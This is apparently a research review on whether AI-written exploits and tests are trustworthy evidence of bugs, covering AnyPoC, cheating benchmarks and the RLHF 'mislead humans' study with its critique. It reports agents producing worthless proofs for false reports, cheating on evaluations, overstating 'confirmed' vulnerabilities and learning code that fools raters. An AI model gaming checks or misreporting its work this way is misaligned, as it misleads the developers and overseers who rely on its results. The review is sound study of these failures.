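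To show that the agents knowingly produced false proof, one would need signs in their working notes that they knew the PoCs were worthless. The researchers read all the records of the agents' work to check whether any agent had copied PoCs from the internet, and found none that had. They don't report how often an agent recognised that its own PoC was invalid. Reward hacking is therefore a plausible explanation, but a habit of delivering whatever the task asks for would explain the results about as well.

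The label fits better when an agent has a known check to pass. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with six leading models in which agents could see one another's submissions. Vaid told agents that their team would accept any work that passed the visible tests. In the first round, with no earlier submissions to copy, 33% cheated. Their passing tests, like the AnyPoC agents' failing programs, met the description of success even though the agents had not done the work.

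### Checking the report before proving it

AnyPoC divides the job among three agents that run on the same model:

1. The analyzer reads the report and the program's code, works out how the bug is supposed to happen, and checks the report's claims. If it finds the report to be false, the process ends there.
2. The generator writes a PoC, runs it and revises it until it seems to trigger the bug. A second prompt then tells it to run the finished PoC again and save the output. It may give up at either point.
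3. The checker receives the report, the PoC and the saved output, but not the generator's reasoning. It states what signal would show that the bug had occurred, runs the PoC again in a fresh workspace, and looks for the signal in the new output. It also judges whether a real user or attacker could cause the same failure.

A false report about Wasmtime, which runs programs in a format called WebAssembly, shows why the fact-check comes first. The report claimed that Wasmtime broke a rule of the programming language Rust by copying zero bytes from a null pointer, an address that points to nothing. The analyzer confirmed that the code contained the copying instruction, but when it compared two versions of Rust's documentation, it found that the rule had changed and the instruction was now permitted. Rerunning a PoC would not have revealed that the report relied on an outdated rule.

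In another case, the report claimed that a program might corrupt a large number by cutting it from 64 bits to 32. The checker decided that a real bug of this kind should trigger a particular error detector. It ran the PoC under several settings without triggering the expected error. It then rejected the PoC, following its instructions to trust its own results over the generator's.

Because the checker chooses a signal for each bug, a PoC does not have to end in a crash. AnyPoC found a fault in Firefox that slowed certain conversions from text to numbers but left the results correct. Its PoC ran the same operation 200,000 times on an affected piece of text, which took 165 milliseconds, and 200,000 times on an unaffected one, which took 5. The comparison shows that the delay comes from the text and not from a slow computer.

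The table below compares AnyPoC with the agents working alone. Each row covers 96 true and 96 false reports.

| Agent | True: valid PoC | True: invalid PoC | True: declined | False: invalid PoC | False: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 43 | 51 | 2 | 92 | 4 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 62 | 6 | 28 | 14 | 82 |
| Codex | 47 | 40 | 9 | 82 | 14 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 61 | 2 | 33 | 4 | 92 |

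With AnyPoC, a PoC became a useful sign that a bug report was true. Of the 82 PoCs from the Claude Code version, 68 belonged to true reports (83%), as did 63 of the 67 from the Codex version (94%).

Most false reports never got as far as a PoC. Averaged over the two versions, AnyPoC rejected 87 of the 96: 62.5 at the fact-check, 18 while the generator was trying to build a PoC, and 6.5 when the checker re-ran the PoC. The last figure makes the checker look weaker than it was, because few false reports reached it. Subtracting the earlier rejections leaves 31 across both versions, of which the checker rejected 13 and accepted 18.

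So independent re-execution still missed more than half of the invalid PoCs that reached it. A program that contains its own fault, like the one sent to curl, fails in any workspace, so running it again only confirms the failure. The checker can reject it only by detecting that the real system never runs or that the conditions are unrealistic. But the checker uses the same model that wrote the PoC, so it may make the same mistake about the program, even without access to the generator's reasoning.

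### What the filter loses

AnyPoC's caution also led it to reject 28 of the 96 true reports with Claude Code and 33 with Codex. It rejects a report when it judges the report false, but also when it cannot build a PoC. On this balanced set, someone who read every rejection as "no bug" would have been wrong for about a quarter of the rejections.

The agents may have been unable to prove many of those rejected bugs anyway. When rerun on the true reports without the fact-check, the Claude Code version produced 65 valid PoCs, only three more than before. Even so, a team could send the rejected reports to a person instead of deleting them.

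The choice of reports may have made AnyPoC look better than it is. The researchers' own tool produced 48 of the false reports, which they picked at random from those AnyPoC had already rejected during an earlier search for bugs. The test therefore excluded any false report that had fooled AnyPoC in that search. This bias is less serious because the other 48 false reports came from the projects' own records, and AnyPoC did equally well on both groups. Counting each report once for each of its two versions, it rejected 87 out of 96 in each group. The agents had internet access, so they could have found the projects' reasons for rejecting the human reports, though the researchers saw no sign of this.

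The selection matters more for the true reports. Those from the tool also came from the earlier search, so the test probably left out real bugs that AnyPoC had wrongly rejected there. AnyPoC rejected 9 and 12 of the tool's 48 true reports, compared with 19 and 21 of the 48 from people. The higher figures, around 40%, are probably a better estimate of the share of real bugs it would reject elsewhere.

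Another limitation is that the people who judged the PoCs had also built AnyPoC. They don't report hiding which system produced each PoC or measuring how often two judges agreed. Whether a setup is realistic can be a close call, so this could have affected the counts of valid and invalid PoCs for true reports. It could hardly have affected the main result for false reports, because any PoC for a false report counted as a failure.

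The test set also contained far more true reports than a critic would normally produce. In the full search, which covered 12 programs, the tool wrote about 2,700 reports, and these led to 121 new bugs. Suppose, then, that 5% of reports are true and that AnyPoC performs as it did in the test. For 1,000 reports, this gives:

| | PoCs for true reports | PoCs for false reports | Share for true reports |
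|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 49 | 910 | 5% |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 35 | 139 | 20% |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 33 | 40 | 45% |

Most of the PoCs that AnyPoC passed on would still be for bugs that don't exist, but a person would have a manageable 73 or 174 to check instead of 959. Three of the researchers handled all 2,700 reports with the system's help. By the time of the study, developers had confirmed 108 of the 121 bugs and fixed 92. They also added 46 of the PoCs to their projects as permanent tests.

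Two runs of Claude Code alone cost about as much per report as AnyPoC with Claude Code ($4.67 compared with $5.02), but together they left people with 366 PoCs to inspect, compared with 82 from AnyPoC. The two runs together proved 56 of the true bugs, and AnyPoC proved 62.

### What newer cheating rates measure

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several generations of stronger models, and how often these would offer a PoC for a false report is unknown. The closest recent figures are for cheating in general. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

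*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan ran each of the benchmark's 25 scenarios five times, so a rate of 0.8% corresponds to about one run in 125, and the differences among the best models could be due to chance. For Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%.

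These rates are not comparable to the 92 out of 96, and they don't show that agents have stopped producing false proof. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or does something it has no permission to do. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. An agent that accepts a false bug report and writes a worthless PoC in good faith has done none of these things, so its cheating rate could be close to zero even if it still offered a PoC for nearly every report.

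Security exercises come closer to the AnyPoC task, because an agent has to prove that its attack succeeded by producing a "flag", text hidden inside a practice system that it should only be able to read after breaking in. An agent that finds the flag some other way has evidence of an attack that never took place. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 such tasks and checked each of the 1,518 attempts. When the instructions did not forbid cheating, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved it, for example by searching the internet for published solutions.

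Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. Such instructions might also reduce invalid PoCs, but only if the agents can detect which of their PoCs are invalid.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported similar behaviour in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which describes cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the tests included five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%.

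A stronger model can still overstate how certain its findings are. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) discusses a security report on curl by Mythos, an Anthropic model released after the AnyPoC test. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but Stenberg points out that only the AI had confirmed them. The curl developers investigated them and accepted one as a vulnerability.

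## Can people tell a good generated test from a bad one?

The curl developers could check Mythos's claims because they know curl thoroughly. In the other cases, the people who exposed misleading tests were usually experts on the software or had a corrected version for comparison. A rater reading a critic's report on unfamiliar code may have neither advantage, so it matters how well programmers in general can judge a test they did not write.

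Four groups of researchers have run controlled experiments that bear on this question. The two largest sets of experiments used tools that predate language models, so they are evidence about people, not about current tools. Most of the tests in these experiments also passed, whereas a critic's tests fail. But in both situations the reader has to decide whether the expected value is right, which takes much the same skill.

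### Expected values copied from faulty code

A tool that has only a program's code can get a test's expected value by running the code and recording the result. For the faulty date parser, this produces a test like `test_old_behaviour`, which requires the parser to accept 29 February 1900. The test passes until someone fixes the leap-year rule, so a reader who sees only that it passes has no reason to suspect the rule.

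Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, gave three AI tools 287 faulty programs by students on an introductory Python course, then ran each resulting set of tests on the faulty program and on a correct solution. Of CoverAgent's 287 sets, 171 (59.6%) passed on the faulty program and failed on the correct one. CoverUp produced tests for only 91 of the programs, and 62 of those sets (68.1%) did the same, as did 12 of GitHub Copilot's 287 sets (4.2%).

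Copilot wrote its tests without running them. CoverAgent and CoverUp ran theirs and discarded or rewrote the ones that failed. When a program is faulty, the failing tests include the ones that reveal the bug. CoverAgent threw away 470 attempted tests that failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one, and CoverUp threw away 400. Copilot kept such tests, and 194 of its test sets (67.6%) exposed the bug.

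The 4.2% figure, however, makes Copilot look slightly better than it was, because a set counts as passing only if all its tests pass. Only 27 of Copilot's sets passed on the faulty program, and 12 of those (44%) failed on the correct one. So for all three tools, a full set of passing tests was poor evidence that the program was correct.

Newer models can make the same mistake. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, gave 11 models the faulty and repaired versions of 318 pieces of real Java code and collected 101,123 tests. In one piece of code, which compares two texts, the faulty version treated "abc" as different from the same three letters stored in another type of object. A model given the repaired version wrote a test that required the two to be equal, but when given the faulty version with the same instructions, it wrote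 one that required them to be unequal.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen do not report how often this happened, and most of their models date from 2025, so the current rate is unknown. They did find that measuring coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, is no substitute for reading the expected values. When the models worked from correct code, those whose tests covered more of the program's branches also caught more bugs (a correlation of 0.86). But when they worked from faulty code, coverage was a very poor guide to whether the tests would catch the bug.

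### Checking tests against a description

In *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests* (Honfi, 2017), 54 graduate students judged whether generated tests were right or wrong. Each student worked on one of two open-source projects, a Bitcoin library or a mathematics library, into which the researchers had put three faults. Microsoft's IntelliTest, which analyses a program to choose inputs and records the outputs as expected values, had generated 15 tests from the faulty code. The students compared each test with the comments describing what the code should do. They had about an hour, and could run and debug the code but not change it.

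The median error rate was 33% for tests that had a fault written into them and 25% for correct tests. Only two of the 54 students judged all 15 tests correctly, and every test misled at least one student. Work experience did not obviously help. Students with one to two years in industry wrongly rejected 27% of the correct tests, compared with 16% for those with less than six months, though this subgroup difference may not replicate.

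*Classifying generated white-box tests* (Honfi and Micskei, 2019) added a second experiment, bringing the total to 106 students and four projects. The median error rate across both experiments was 20%, and the students took an average of two minutes per test.

To see how much such a reader helps, suppose that 20 out of 100 generated tests are faulty (an invented figure) and that the reader makes mistakes at the 2017 rates. The reader accepts 60 correct tests and about 7 faulty ones, and rejects 20 correct tests and about 13 faulty ones. About 10% of the accepted tests are faulty, compared with 20% of all the tests. But three in five of the rejected tests are correct, so a programmer who looked for a bug behind each rejection would usually find none.

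Some mistakes came from gaps in the descriptions. Most students misjudged a test for the Bitcoin library that expected the code to stop with an error. The error was correct, but the comment on that code didn't mention it, so students had to infer it from the comment on other code that it called. In the mathematics library, one test used the number 171. The documentation warned that numbers above 170 would overflow, but didn't specify that the result would be infinity. Honfi suggests that students expected an error instead.

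### Faults that testers left in place

The students in that study only had to judge tests. In *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?*, Fraser, Staats and colleagues (2015) gave people generated tests as a starting point for finding bugs. Their two experiments had 97 participants, mostly students at the University of Sheffield. Each participant had an hour to test a piece of Java code against its documentation. The code contained five planted faults. Some participants wrote all their tests by hand, and others started from tests generated by EvoSuite, which also records the code's current output as the expected value. In the second experiment, everyone did one session of each kind, on different code.

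EvoSuite's users had to correct any expected value that disagreed with the documentation, so that the test would fail and reveal a fault. The table gives averages per participant for the four pieces of code, which handle command-line options, fractions, document headers and lists of whole numbers.

| Code | Faults that corrected EvoSuite tests could reveal | Found with EvoSuite, 1st experiment | Found by hand, 1st experiment | Found with EvoSuite, 2nd experiment | Found by hand, 2nd experiment |
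|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option | 3.0 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Rational | 2.86 | 2.29 | 2.60 | 1.92 | 1.17 |
| DocType | 2.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| ArrayIntList | not given | not used | not used | 0.75 | 0.08 |

(The figures for faults that the tests could reveal come from the first experiment.)

EvoSuite greatly increased coverage. For Option in the first experiment, tests written with it covered a median of 86% of the branches, compared with 21% for tests written by hand. But no difference in the number of faults found was statistically significant. With at most 12 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

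For Option, EvoSuite's tests already triggered three of the five faults on average, and the tests contained the wrong results as expected values. Participants only had to notice and correct these values, yet they found an average of 0.38 faults each. In the first experiment, the average number of incorrect tests did not fall over the hour, and it rose slightly for EvoSuite's users. In the second, some participants reduced their number of incorrect tests and others didn't.

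Because of a configuration mistake, the first experiment also accidentally tested whether people recognise a spurious failure. While generating tests for DocType, EvoSuite could not load another part of the same program, so it wrote tests that expected an error about the missing part. When the participants ran these tests, the part loaded normally, the expected error did not occur, and the tests failed. The environment caused these failures, as it did many of those in SWT-Bench.

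None of the participants mentioned the problem. They tended to delete five to ten of the generated tests in the first ten minutes, so some may have realised that those tests were useless but not asked why. Few were willing to throw out the whole set, and most participants spent much of the hour trying to use it.

These results may not apply directly to AI-written tests. EvoSuite puts strings such as "MGRFCXLD" in its tests and gives the tests names like `test11`. A language model would probably choose realistic values and descriptive names, which make a correct expectation easier to confirm but could also make a wrong one look more plausible.

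### When tests and visible values help

Tests can also help people judge code better. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) studied how 15 Microsoft staff and doctoral students judged AI-written code. For each of three small programming tasks, participants had to say which of five functions, if any, was correct. Four were faulty functions written by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and one was correct.

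Each participant used three assistants, one for each task. One only displayed the five functions. With another, participants first saw two AI-written tests and judged whether each should pass, and the assistant then removed the functions that contradicted their answers. The third worked the same way but hid each test's expected value, which participants had to supply.

| | No tests | Tests with the expected value shown | Tests with the expected value hidden |
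|---|---|---|---|
| Average correctness | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Average time, in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Average confidence, out of 20 | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The improvement from 0.40 to 0.84 is statistically reliable, unlike the one from 0.40 to 0.64. Part of the benefit may come from the shorter list, since participants who answered the questions correctly had only three or four functions to compare. But luck alone can't explain the improvement, because a random choice among three functions would be right only a third of the time.

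Participants' confidence barely differed between the assistants. Those who saw no tests were right less than half as often as those who saw tests with expected values, but felt nearly as sure. In this study, those tests made people's confidence more justified without inflating it.

In one task, both tests had the wrong expected value. One required a function that looks for lowercase letters joined by an underscore to accept "Hello_world", which has a capital letter. Everyone who saw these expected values rejected them.

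The result was different for a subtler task, finding the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. The test used the list 1, 2, 4, 6, for which the correct answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the expected value agreed with it, but when the assistant hid the value, half of the participants answered 3, the first gap inside the list. So some of those who agreed with 0 probably would not have reached it on their own. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted a test that wrongly expected 3, but nobody in the study saw one.

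In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave people a different kind of executable evidence. Their editor showed the program's computed values next to each line and updated them whenever the code changed. Eight participants used this editor. Another nine ran the code with an ordinary button and could add commands to print values. Everyone did two ten-minute tasks, each with five AI suggestions to judge.

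In one task, the program had to find the most common pair of letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first pair in a tie. None of the suggestions was correct, and three participants without live values submitted a faulty program they believed was right, which Ferdowsi and colleagues call over-reliance. The other task was to calculate statistics from a table, and two of the five suggestions were correct. Three participants without live values ran out of time before they finished judging the suggestions, which the researchers count as under-reliance. No participant with live values had either problem.

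The paper's abstract concludes that live values can reduce both problems but omits that the difference was not statistically significant in either task (p = 0.206). One person failed in both tasks, so five of the nine people without live values failed at least once, compared with none of the eight who had them. By the same kind of test, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. But that calculation combines two different kinds of failure and nobody planned it in advance, so the result is only promising.

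Live values show what the code did, but the person has to decide whether that was right. Meta similarly described a change in behaviour to its engineers and asked whether it was intended. In the letter-pair task, five of the eight people with live values found the mistake by noticing two pairs with the same count. A test that checked only the final answer would not have shown those counts.

### Why people accept a bad test

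People may accept a bad test because they take the fact that it ran as proof, because they can't work out the right answer, or because they don't have time to check. Each cause would need a different remedy. For example, a warning about spurious failures might help someone who trusts anything that runs, but not someone who doesn't know how the program should behave.

Lack of time explains little in these experiments. In Honfi's study, the longest session lasted 55 minutes, and most students reported that they'd had enough time. In the first experiment by Fraser and colleagues, 33 of the 49 participants said the same and three strongly disagreed. Participants in the study by Fakhoury and colleagues used about five of their 15 minutes on average. The clearest exceptions are the three people who ran out of time on the statistics task. However, none of the experiments compared a short time limit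 with a long one, and a rater at work may have far less time than these participants.

Honfi's results also make it unlikely that people simply assume a passing test is correct. The tests recorded what the faulty code did, so they passed whether or not the behaviour was right. Students who took a pass as proof would have accepted every test, but these students rejected a quarter of the correct ones. They wrongly accepted some tests and wrongly rejected others, which suggests that they often didn't know the right answer.

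Hiding the expected value in the missing-number task gives more direct evidence for the same explanation, because it changed only whether people saw the answer or had to produce it. The explanation may also help explain why EvoSuite's users told Fraser and colleagues that confirming an expected value was easier than writing one. Confirming a value can feel easy because the reader doesn't have to work it out, and in that case the confirmation is little evidence that the value is right. Those users left many wrong values in their tests, which fits this explanation but could also come from trusting tests too much because they ran.

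The three people who accepted a faulty letter-pair program had different reasons. One never ran the code, so a successful run can't have persuaded them. The other two each ran one suggestion on the example text and failed to notice the tie. They came closest to treating a run as proof, but the most common pair was hard to identify by eye, so they may have had no easy way to check the output. One of them was persuaded at least as much by a false comment at the top of the program that it resolved ties alphabetically.

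The best-supported explanation is therefore that people can't work out the right answer. But none of these experiments varied only whether people saw a test run, so none isolates the effect of seeing one.

### An experiment that would measure overtrust

None of the four groups compared raters who read a false criticism as prose with raters who read the same criticism and also saw a failing test. That comparison would show how much a failing test increases raters' belief in a false criticism. The newest of these experiments used GPT-3.5, and none of them had an AI critic try to convince people that code had a bug.

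Raters could judge the false claim that `parse_date` should reject 29 February 2000. Some would read only the claim and the code, while others would also see `test_year_2000` and watch it fail. Each rater would then say how likely the claim is to be true and whether they would ask for a change to the code. The raters should not have written the code, since authors often know things about its purpose that other readers don't.

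The experiment would need true claims as well, or raters would learn to reject everything. Suppose that the researchers prepare 100 claims, half of them true, and write a failing test for each. They tell all the raters that half of the claims are true, and that every claim has a failing test whether it is true or not. The existence of a failing test then carries no information, which was nearly the case for Claude Code's PoCs in the AnyPoC study. A rater can learn something only by reading the test. Invented results might look like this:

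| | Average confidence in true claims | Average confidence in false claims | Average over all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose only | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Prose and a failing test | 90% | 60% | 75% |

Raters who saw the tests distinguished true claims from false ones by 30 percentage points, compared with 20 for raters who did not see them. They also overtrusted the claims by 25 points, since their average confidence was 75% and only half of the claims were true. The tests would have both informed and misled these raters, which a study that reported only the number of correct answers could miss.

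A failing test also makes a report longer and more specific, which could persuade people even if they never saw the test run. A third group should therefore read the claim and the test's code without seeing a result. If this group were as confident as the group that saw "FAILED", the extra detail alone would explain the effect.

The researchers could make two further changes to separate the explanations for wrong acceptances. First, they could give some raters a note stating the relevant requirement, such as the full leap-year rule. If these raters rejected the claim about 29 February 2000 while the others accepted it, the others probably didn't know the right answer. If raters with the note still accepted the claim, they more likely did so because they trusted the test failure. Second, the researchers could give some raters two minutes per claim and others unlimited time.

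The false claims should be paired with several kinds of misleading test. A note about leap years would not help anyone recognise a mock that returns the wrong date or a table that the test has altered. For those, the note would have to describe how the real component behaves or what state the program is normally in. Results could differ widely between kinds of test, and an average would hide which kinds raters need help with.

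Such an experiment would have to be larger than the recent ones. If raters accepted 40% of the false claims presented as prose and 55% of those presented with a failing test, researchers would need about 170 judgements of false claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if each rater gave several judgements. Fakhoury and colleagues had about 15 judgements for each assistant.

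## Programs trained to pass the tests that raters write

None of those experiments compared a model before and after training that rewarded it for winning a judge's approval. Such training is a form of optimization pressure, meaning training, selection or repeated attempts that favour whatever scores well with a judge or an automatic check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on how such training affects raters who can run code.

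Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. Developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Wen and colleagues suspected that a model could raise its score by making its answers more convincing without making them correct more often. They tested this on questions about long stories and on programming puzzles.

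### A reward that imitates a hurried rater

The puzzles came from APPS, a benchmark in which each puzzle has a description, a sample solution and, on average, 34 tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its puzzle. The researchers first trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate the sample solutions. The "original model" below is the model after this training.

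The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they studied how raters worked. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and kept the inputs simple. The researchers therefore rewarded the model when its program passed the puzzle's two simplest tests, meaning the two that the original model's programs passed most often. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between raters and higher than the 0.49 for the full set of tests.

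Ten students then judged programs written by the original model and the trained one, without knowing which model had written each one. All studied computer science or electronic engineering and had experience with Python. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had hired 20 people and, after a practice round, dropped the ten who cheated or were careless.

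| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that raters accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Average time per program, in seconds | 540 | 558 |

Raters approved 14.3 percentage points more of the trained model's programs, although hardly any more of them were correct. The first row covers only puzzles that both models got wrong, so the increase cannot come from the two models failing on different puzzles.

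A rough calculation shows how much weaker a rater's approval became as evidence that a program was correct after training. Suppose 35 of every 100 programs are correct, about what the original model achieved, and raters accept 65% of the correct ones from either model (an invented figure). With the original model, they accept about 23 correct programs and 19 wrong ones, so an accepted program is correct 54% of the time. With the trained model, they accept 31 wrong ones, so an accepted program is correct only 42% of the time. Someone who rejected every program without looking would have been wrong about 35% of the time, less often than the raters were with the trained model's programs.

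Lack of effort does not explain the result, since the raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Wen and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Error rates rose for nine of the ten raters, which is slightly stronger evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But all ten judged programs from a single trained model, so neither figure measures how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

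The study is less informative about overtrust, because the payments encouraged raters to overstate their confidence. A correct verdict earned $9 if the rater claimed to be certain and $4 at 75% confidence, while "unsure" earned $2. A wrong verdict still earned $1 or $2. A rater who guessed at random and claimed certainty could therefore expect $5. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability.

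### How a wrong program got through

Wen and colleagues read the raters' explanations to find out why raters accepted more wrong programs. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test that a rater wrote, while some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five of the rater's tests. The model had no access to those tests, but they resembled the simple tests it had been rewarded for passing.

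The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read because they had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more complicated branches and loops. Raters who could not follow the code had to rely on tests.

Many raters also began by looking for code that might read past the end of a list, and the trained model made this mistake less often. Its remaining mistakes tended to produce ordinary-looking output instead of a crash, which made them harder to notice.

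One of the paper's examples is a puzzle about a list of 1s and −1s. Each query gives a first and a last position. The program must answer 1 if the whole list can be rearranged so that the numbers from the first position through the last add up to 0, and 0 otherwise. The correct answer is 1 only when the range has an even length and the list has enough 1s and enough −1s for each to fill half the range.

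The original model's program sorts the list and then calls a short function, `check`, that uses only the first and last numbers. A rater can see this by reading the function. The program passed 58.3% of the puzzle's tests.

The trained model's program has no helper functions. It keeps a running total inside nested loops, subtracts a single number from it and compares the result with 0, a calculation that has little to do with the puzzle. It passed only 26.8% of the puzzle's tests but every test that the rater wrote.

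To see how this can happen, suppose a rater tries the list 1, −1, 1. The test is invented, but the answers are the ones that the two published programs give:

| Positions | Correct answer | Original model's program | Trained model's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The trained model's program is worse than the original model's, but the first three queries reveal a fault only in the original's. A rater who stopped there would have seen the trained model's program give three correct answers, including both a 0 and a 1. Both programs fail the fourth query. The trained model's program answers 0 whenever the range reaches the end of the list, so even a test on the two-item list 1, −1 would have revealed the error.

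This explanation relies on selected examples and average measures of complexity. The researchers did not count how many wrong approvals followed passing tests. They also had no group that could only read the code, so the study does not show that running tests made anyone's judgement worse. Raters might have done even worse without tests, as raters without tests did in the experiment by Fakhoury and colleagues.

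"Mislead" in the paper's title describes the effect on raters and does not imply that the model knew its programs were wrong. The reward depended only on two test results and did not directly favour code that people find hard to read, so the unreadable code was probably a side effect.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. The probe worked almost perfectly on a different model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on this one. Perhaps this model had no internal sign that its programs were wrong, or perhaps the probe measured the wrong thing.

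### Missing text in the training data

ICLR, a leading AI conference, published the study in 2025. Its 2026 blog track includes a critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the study, but when they reran the story half, their trained models picked the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, so they went through the code to find out why.

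Chandna and colleagues found two problems in the story half. The training software cut each story off after a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), which in roughly 87% of cases left too little text to determine the answer. The reward model, which scored the answers, was not given the story, so it could not check them against it. Under these conditions, the model being trained could do little to raise its score except sound convincing.

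Wen and colleagues ran the story half with two reward models. Chandna and colleagues corrected and reran only the version whose reward model was trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. They supplied the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

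They conclude that the missing text alone caused the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, but their results don't quite support this. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but the pattern did not return, so the newer model or the new instructions may have been enough to remove it. They did not test those two changes separately, partly because each run needed eight expensive processors for about three days. They also did not repeat the experiment with human raters.

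Chandna and colleagues consider it clear in theory that training a model to win people's approval gives it an incentive to mislead them, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. But they argue that this study's setup was too unrealistic to show how often ordinary RLHF has that effect, and probably exaggerated the size of the effect.

### Does the criticism reach the programming result?

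The software limited the programming model to 384 tokens each of input and output, and the input limit cut off the end of about a third of the puzzle descriptions. In the fuller online version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues suggest that these limits could have made the code harder to read. The model might have written denser code to fit the output limit, or more complicated code to cover requirements missing from its input.

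The critics add that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the programming effect. They measured the original model's accuracy at 35%, close to the figure in the study, but they did not retrain the model or ask anyone to judge its programs. The criticism has therefore not refuted the programming result, but nobody has replicated it either.

The original study also contains some evidence that the limits were not the main cause. In an additional run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only when its program passed all of a puzzle's tests. Correctness improved, and the rise in wrong approvals was much smaller. If this run had the same length limits, which seems likely, then the limits alone cannot account for the larger rise under the two-test reward. (The raters judged only 160 puzzles for this comparison, instead of 250.)

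The paper's examples also count against saving space as an explanation for the trained model's code. In the list puzzle, the trained model's program is longer than the original model's. But these are a few examples chosen to illustrate a point, and they are compatible with the suggestion that missing requirements led to more complicated code. Settling the matter would require repeating the training with complete descriptions and a higher output limit, then having raters judge the programs.

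The online version includes Wen and colleagues' response to the critique. They say they deliberately built flaws into the rewards to imitate flawed human supervision, but never rewarded the model for deceiving people or told it to do so. They therefore still call the effect unintended, though they accept that people can disagree about what counts as unintended. They also defend cutting off text as realistic, saying that popular training software does it and many companies cannot afford to train on long texts.

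The reply is more convincing for the programming half than for the story half. Chandna and colleagues point out that the paper describes the training as standard practice but never mentions that the stories were shortened or that the reward model had no access to the shortened versions. The paper does explain the two-test reward and the reasons for choosing it, so readers could judge whether it fairly imitated a rater with little time.

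In the programming half, the training reward came from a weak automatic check designed to resemble what raters do, not from human feedback. The experiment is good evidence that training a model to pass simple tests makes its wrong programs more likely to get past people who rely on such tests. It is weaker evidence about RLHF, where the reward comes from people's judgements and might also reflect whether they could understand the code. The model was small even by 2024 standards, and the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

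### Evidence that acquits and evidence that condemns

Bad programs passed the students' tests, so raters accepted programs they should have rejected. A critic's misleading test causes the opposite error, because good code fails it and the rater then believes in a flaw that isn't there.

Passing and failing tests mislead for different reasons. In the list puzzle, each pass was genuine, since the real program ran and a rater could have had the right expected value for every query. The mistake was to assume that a program with three right answers would get the others right too. A single genuine failure, however, proves that a program has a fault, so a failing test misleads when the failure is not genuine, for example because a mock produced it or because nobody required the behaviour that the test expects.

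Passing and failing tests also need different checks. When a program passes its tests, a rater can make that evidence more convincing by adding other kinds of tests, though no practical number will rule out every fault. When a program fails a test, more failing tests from the same critic may not help, because they can all share one wrong assumption. The rater has to examine the test itself, which can be hard but only involves checking one input, one expected result and the conditions of one run.

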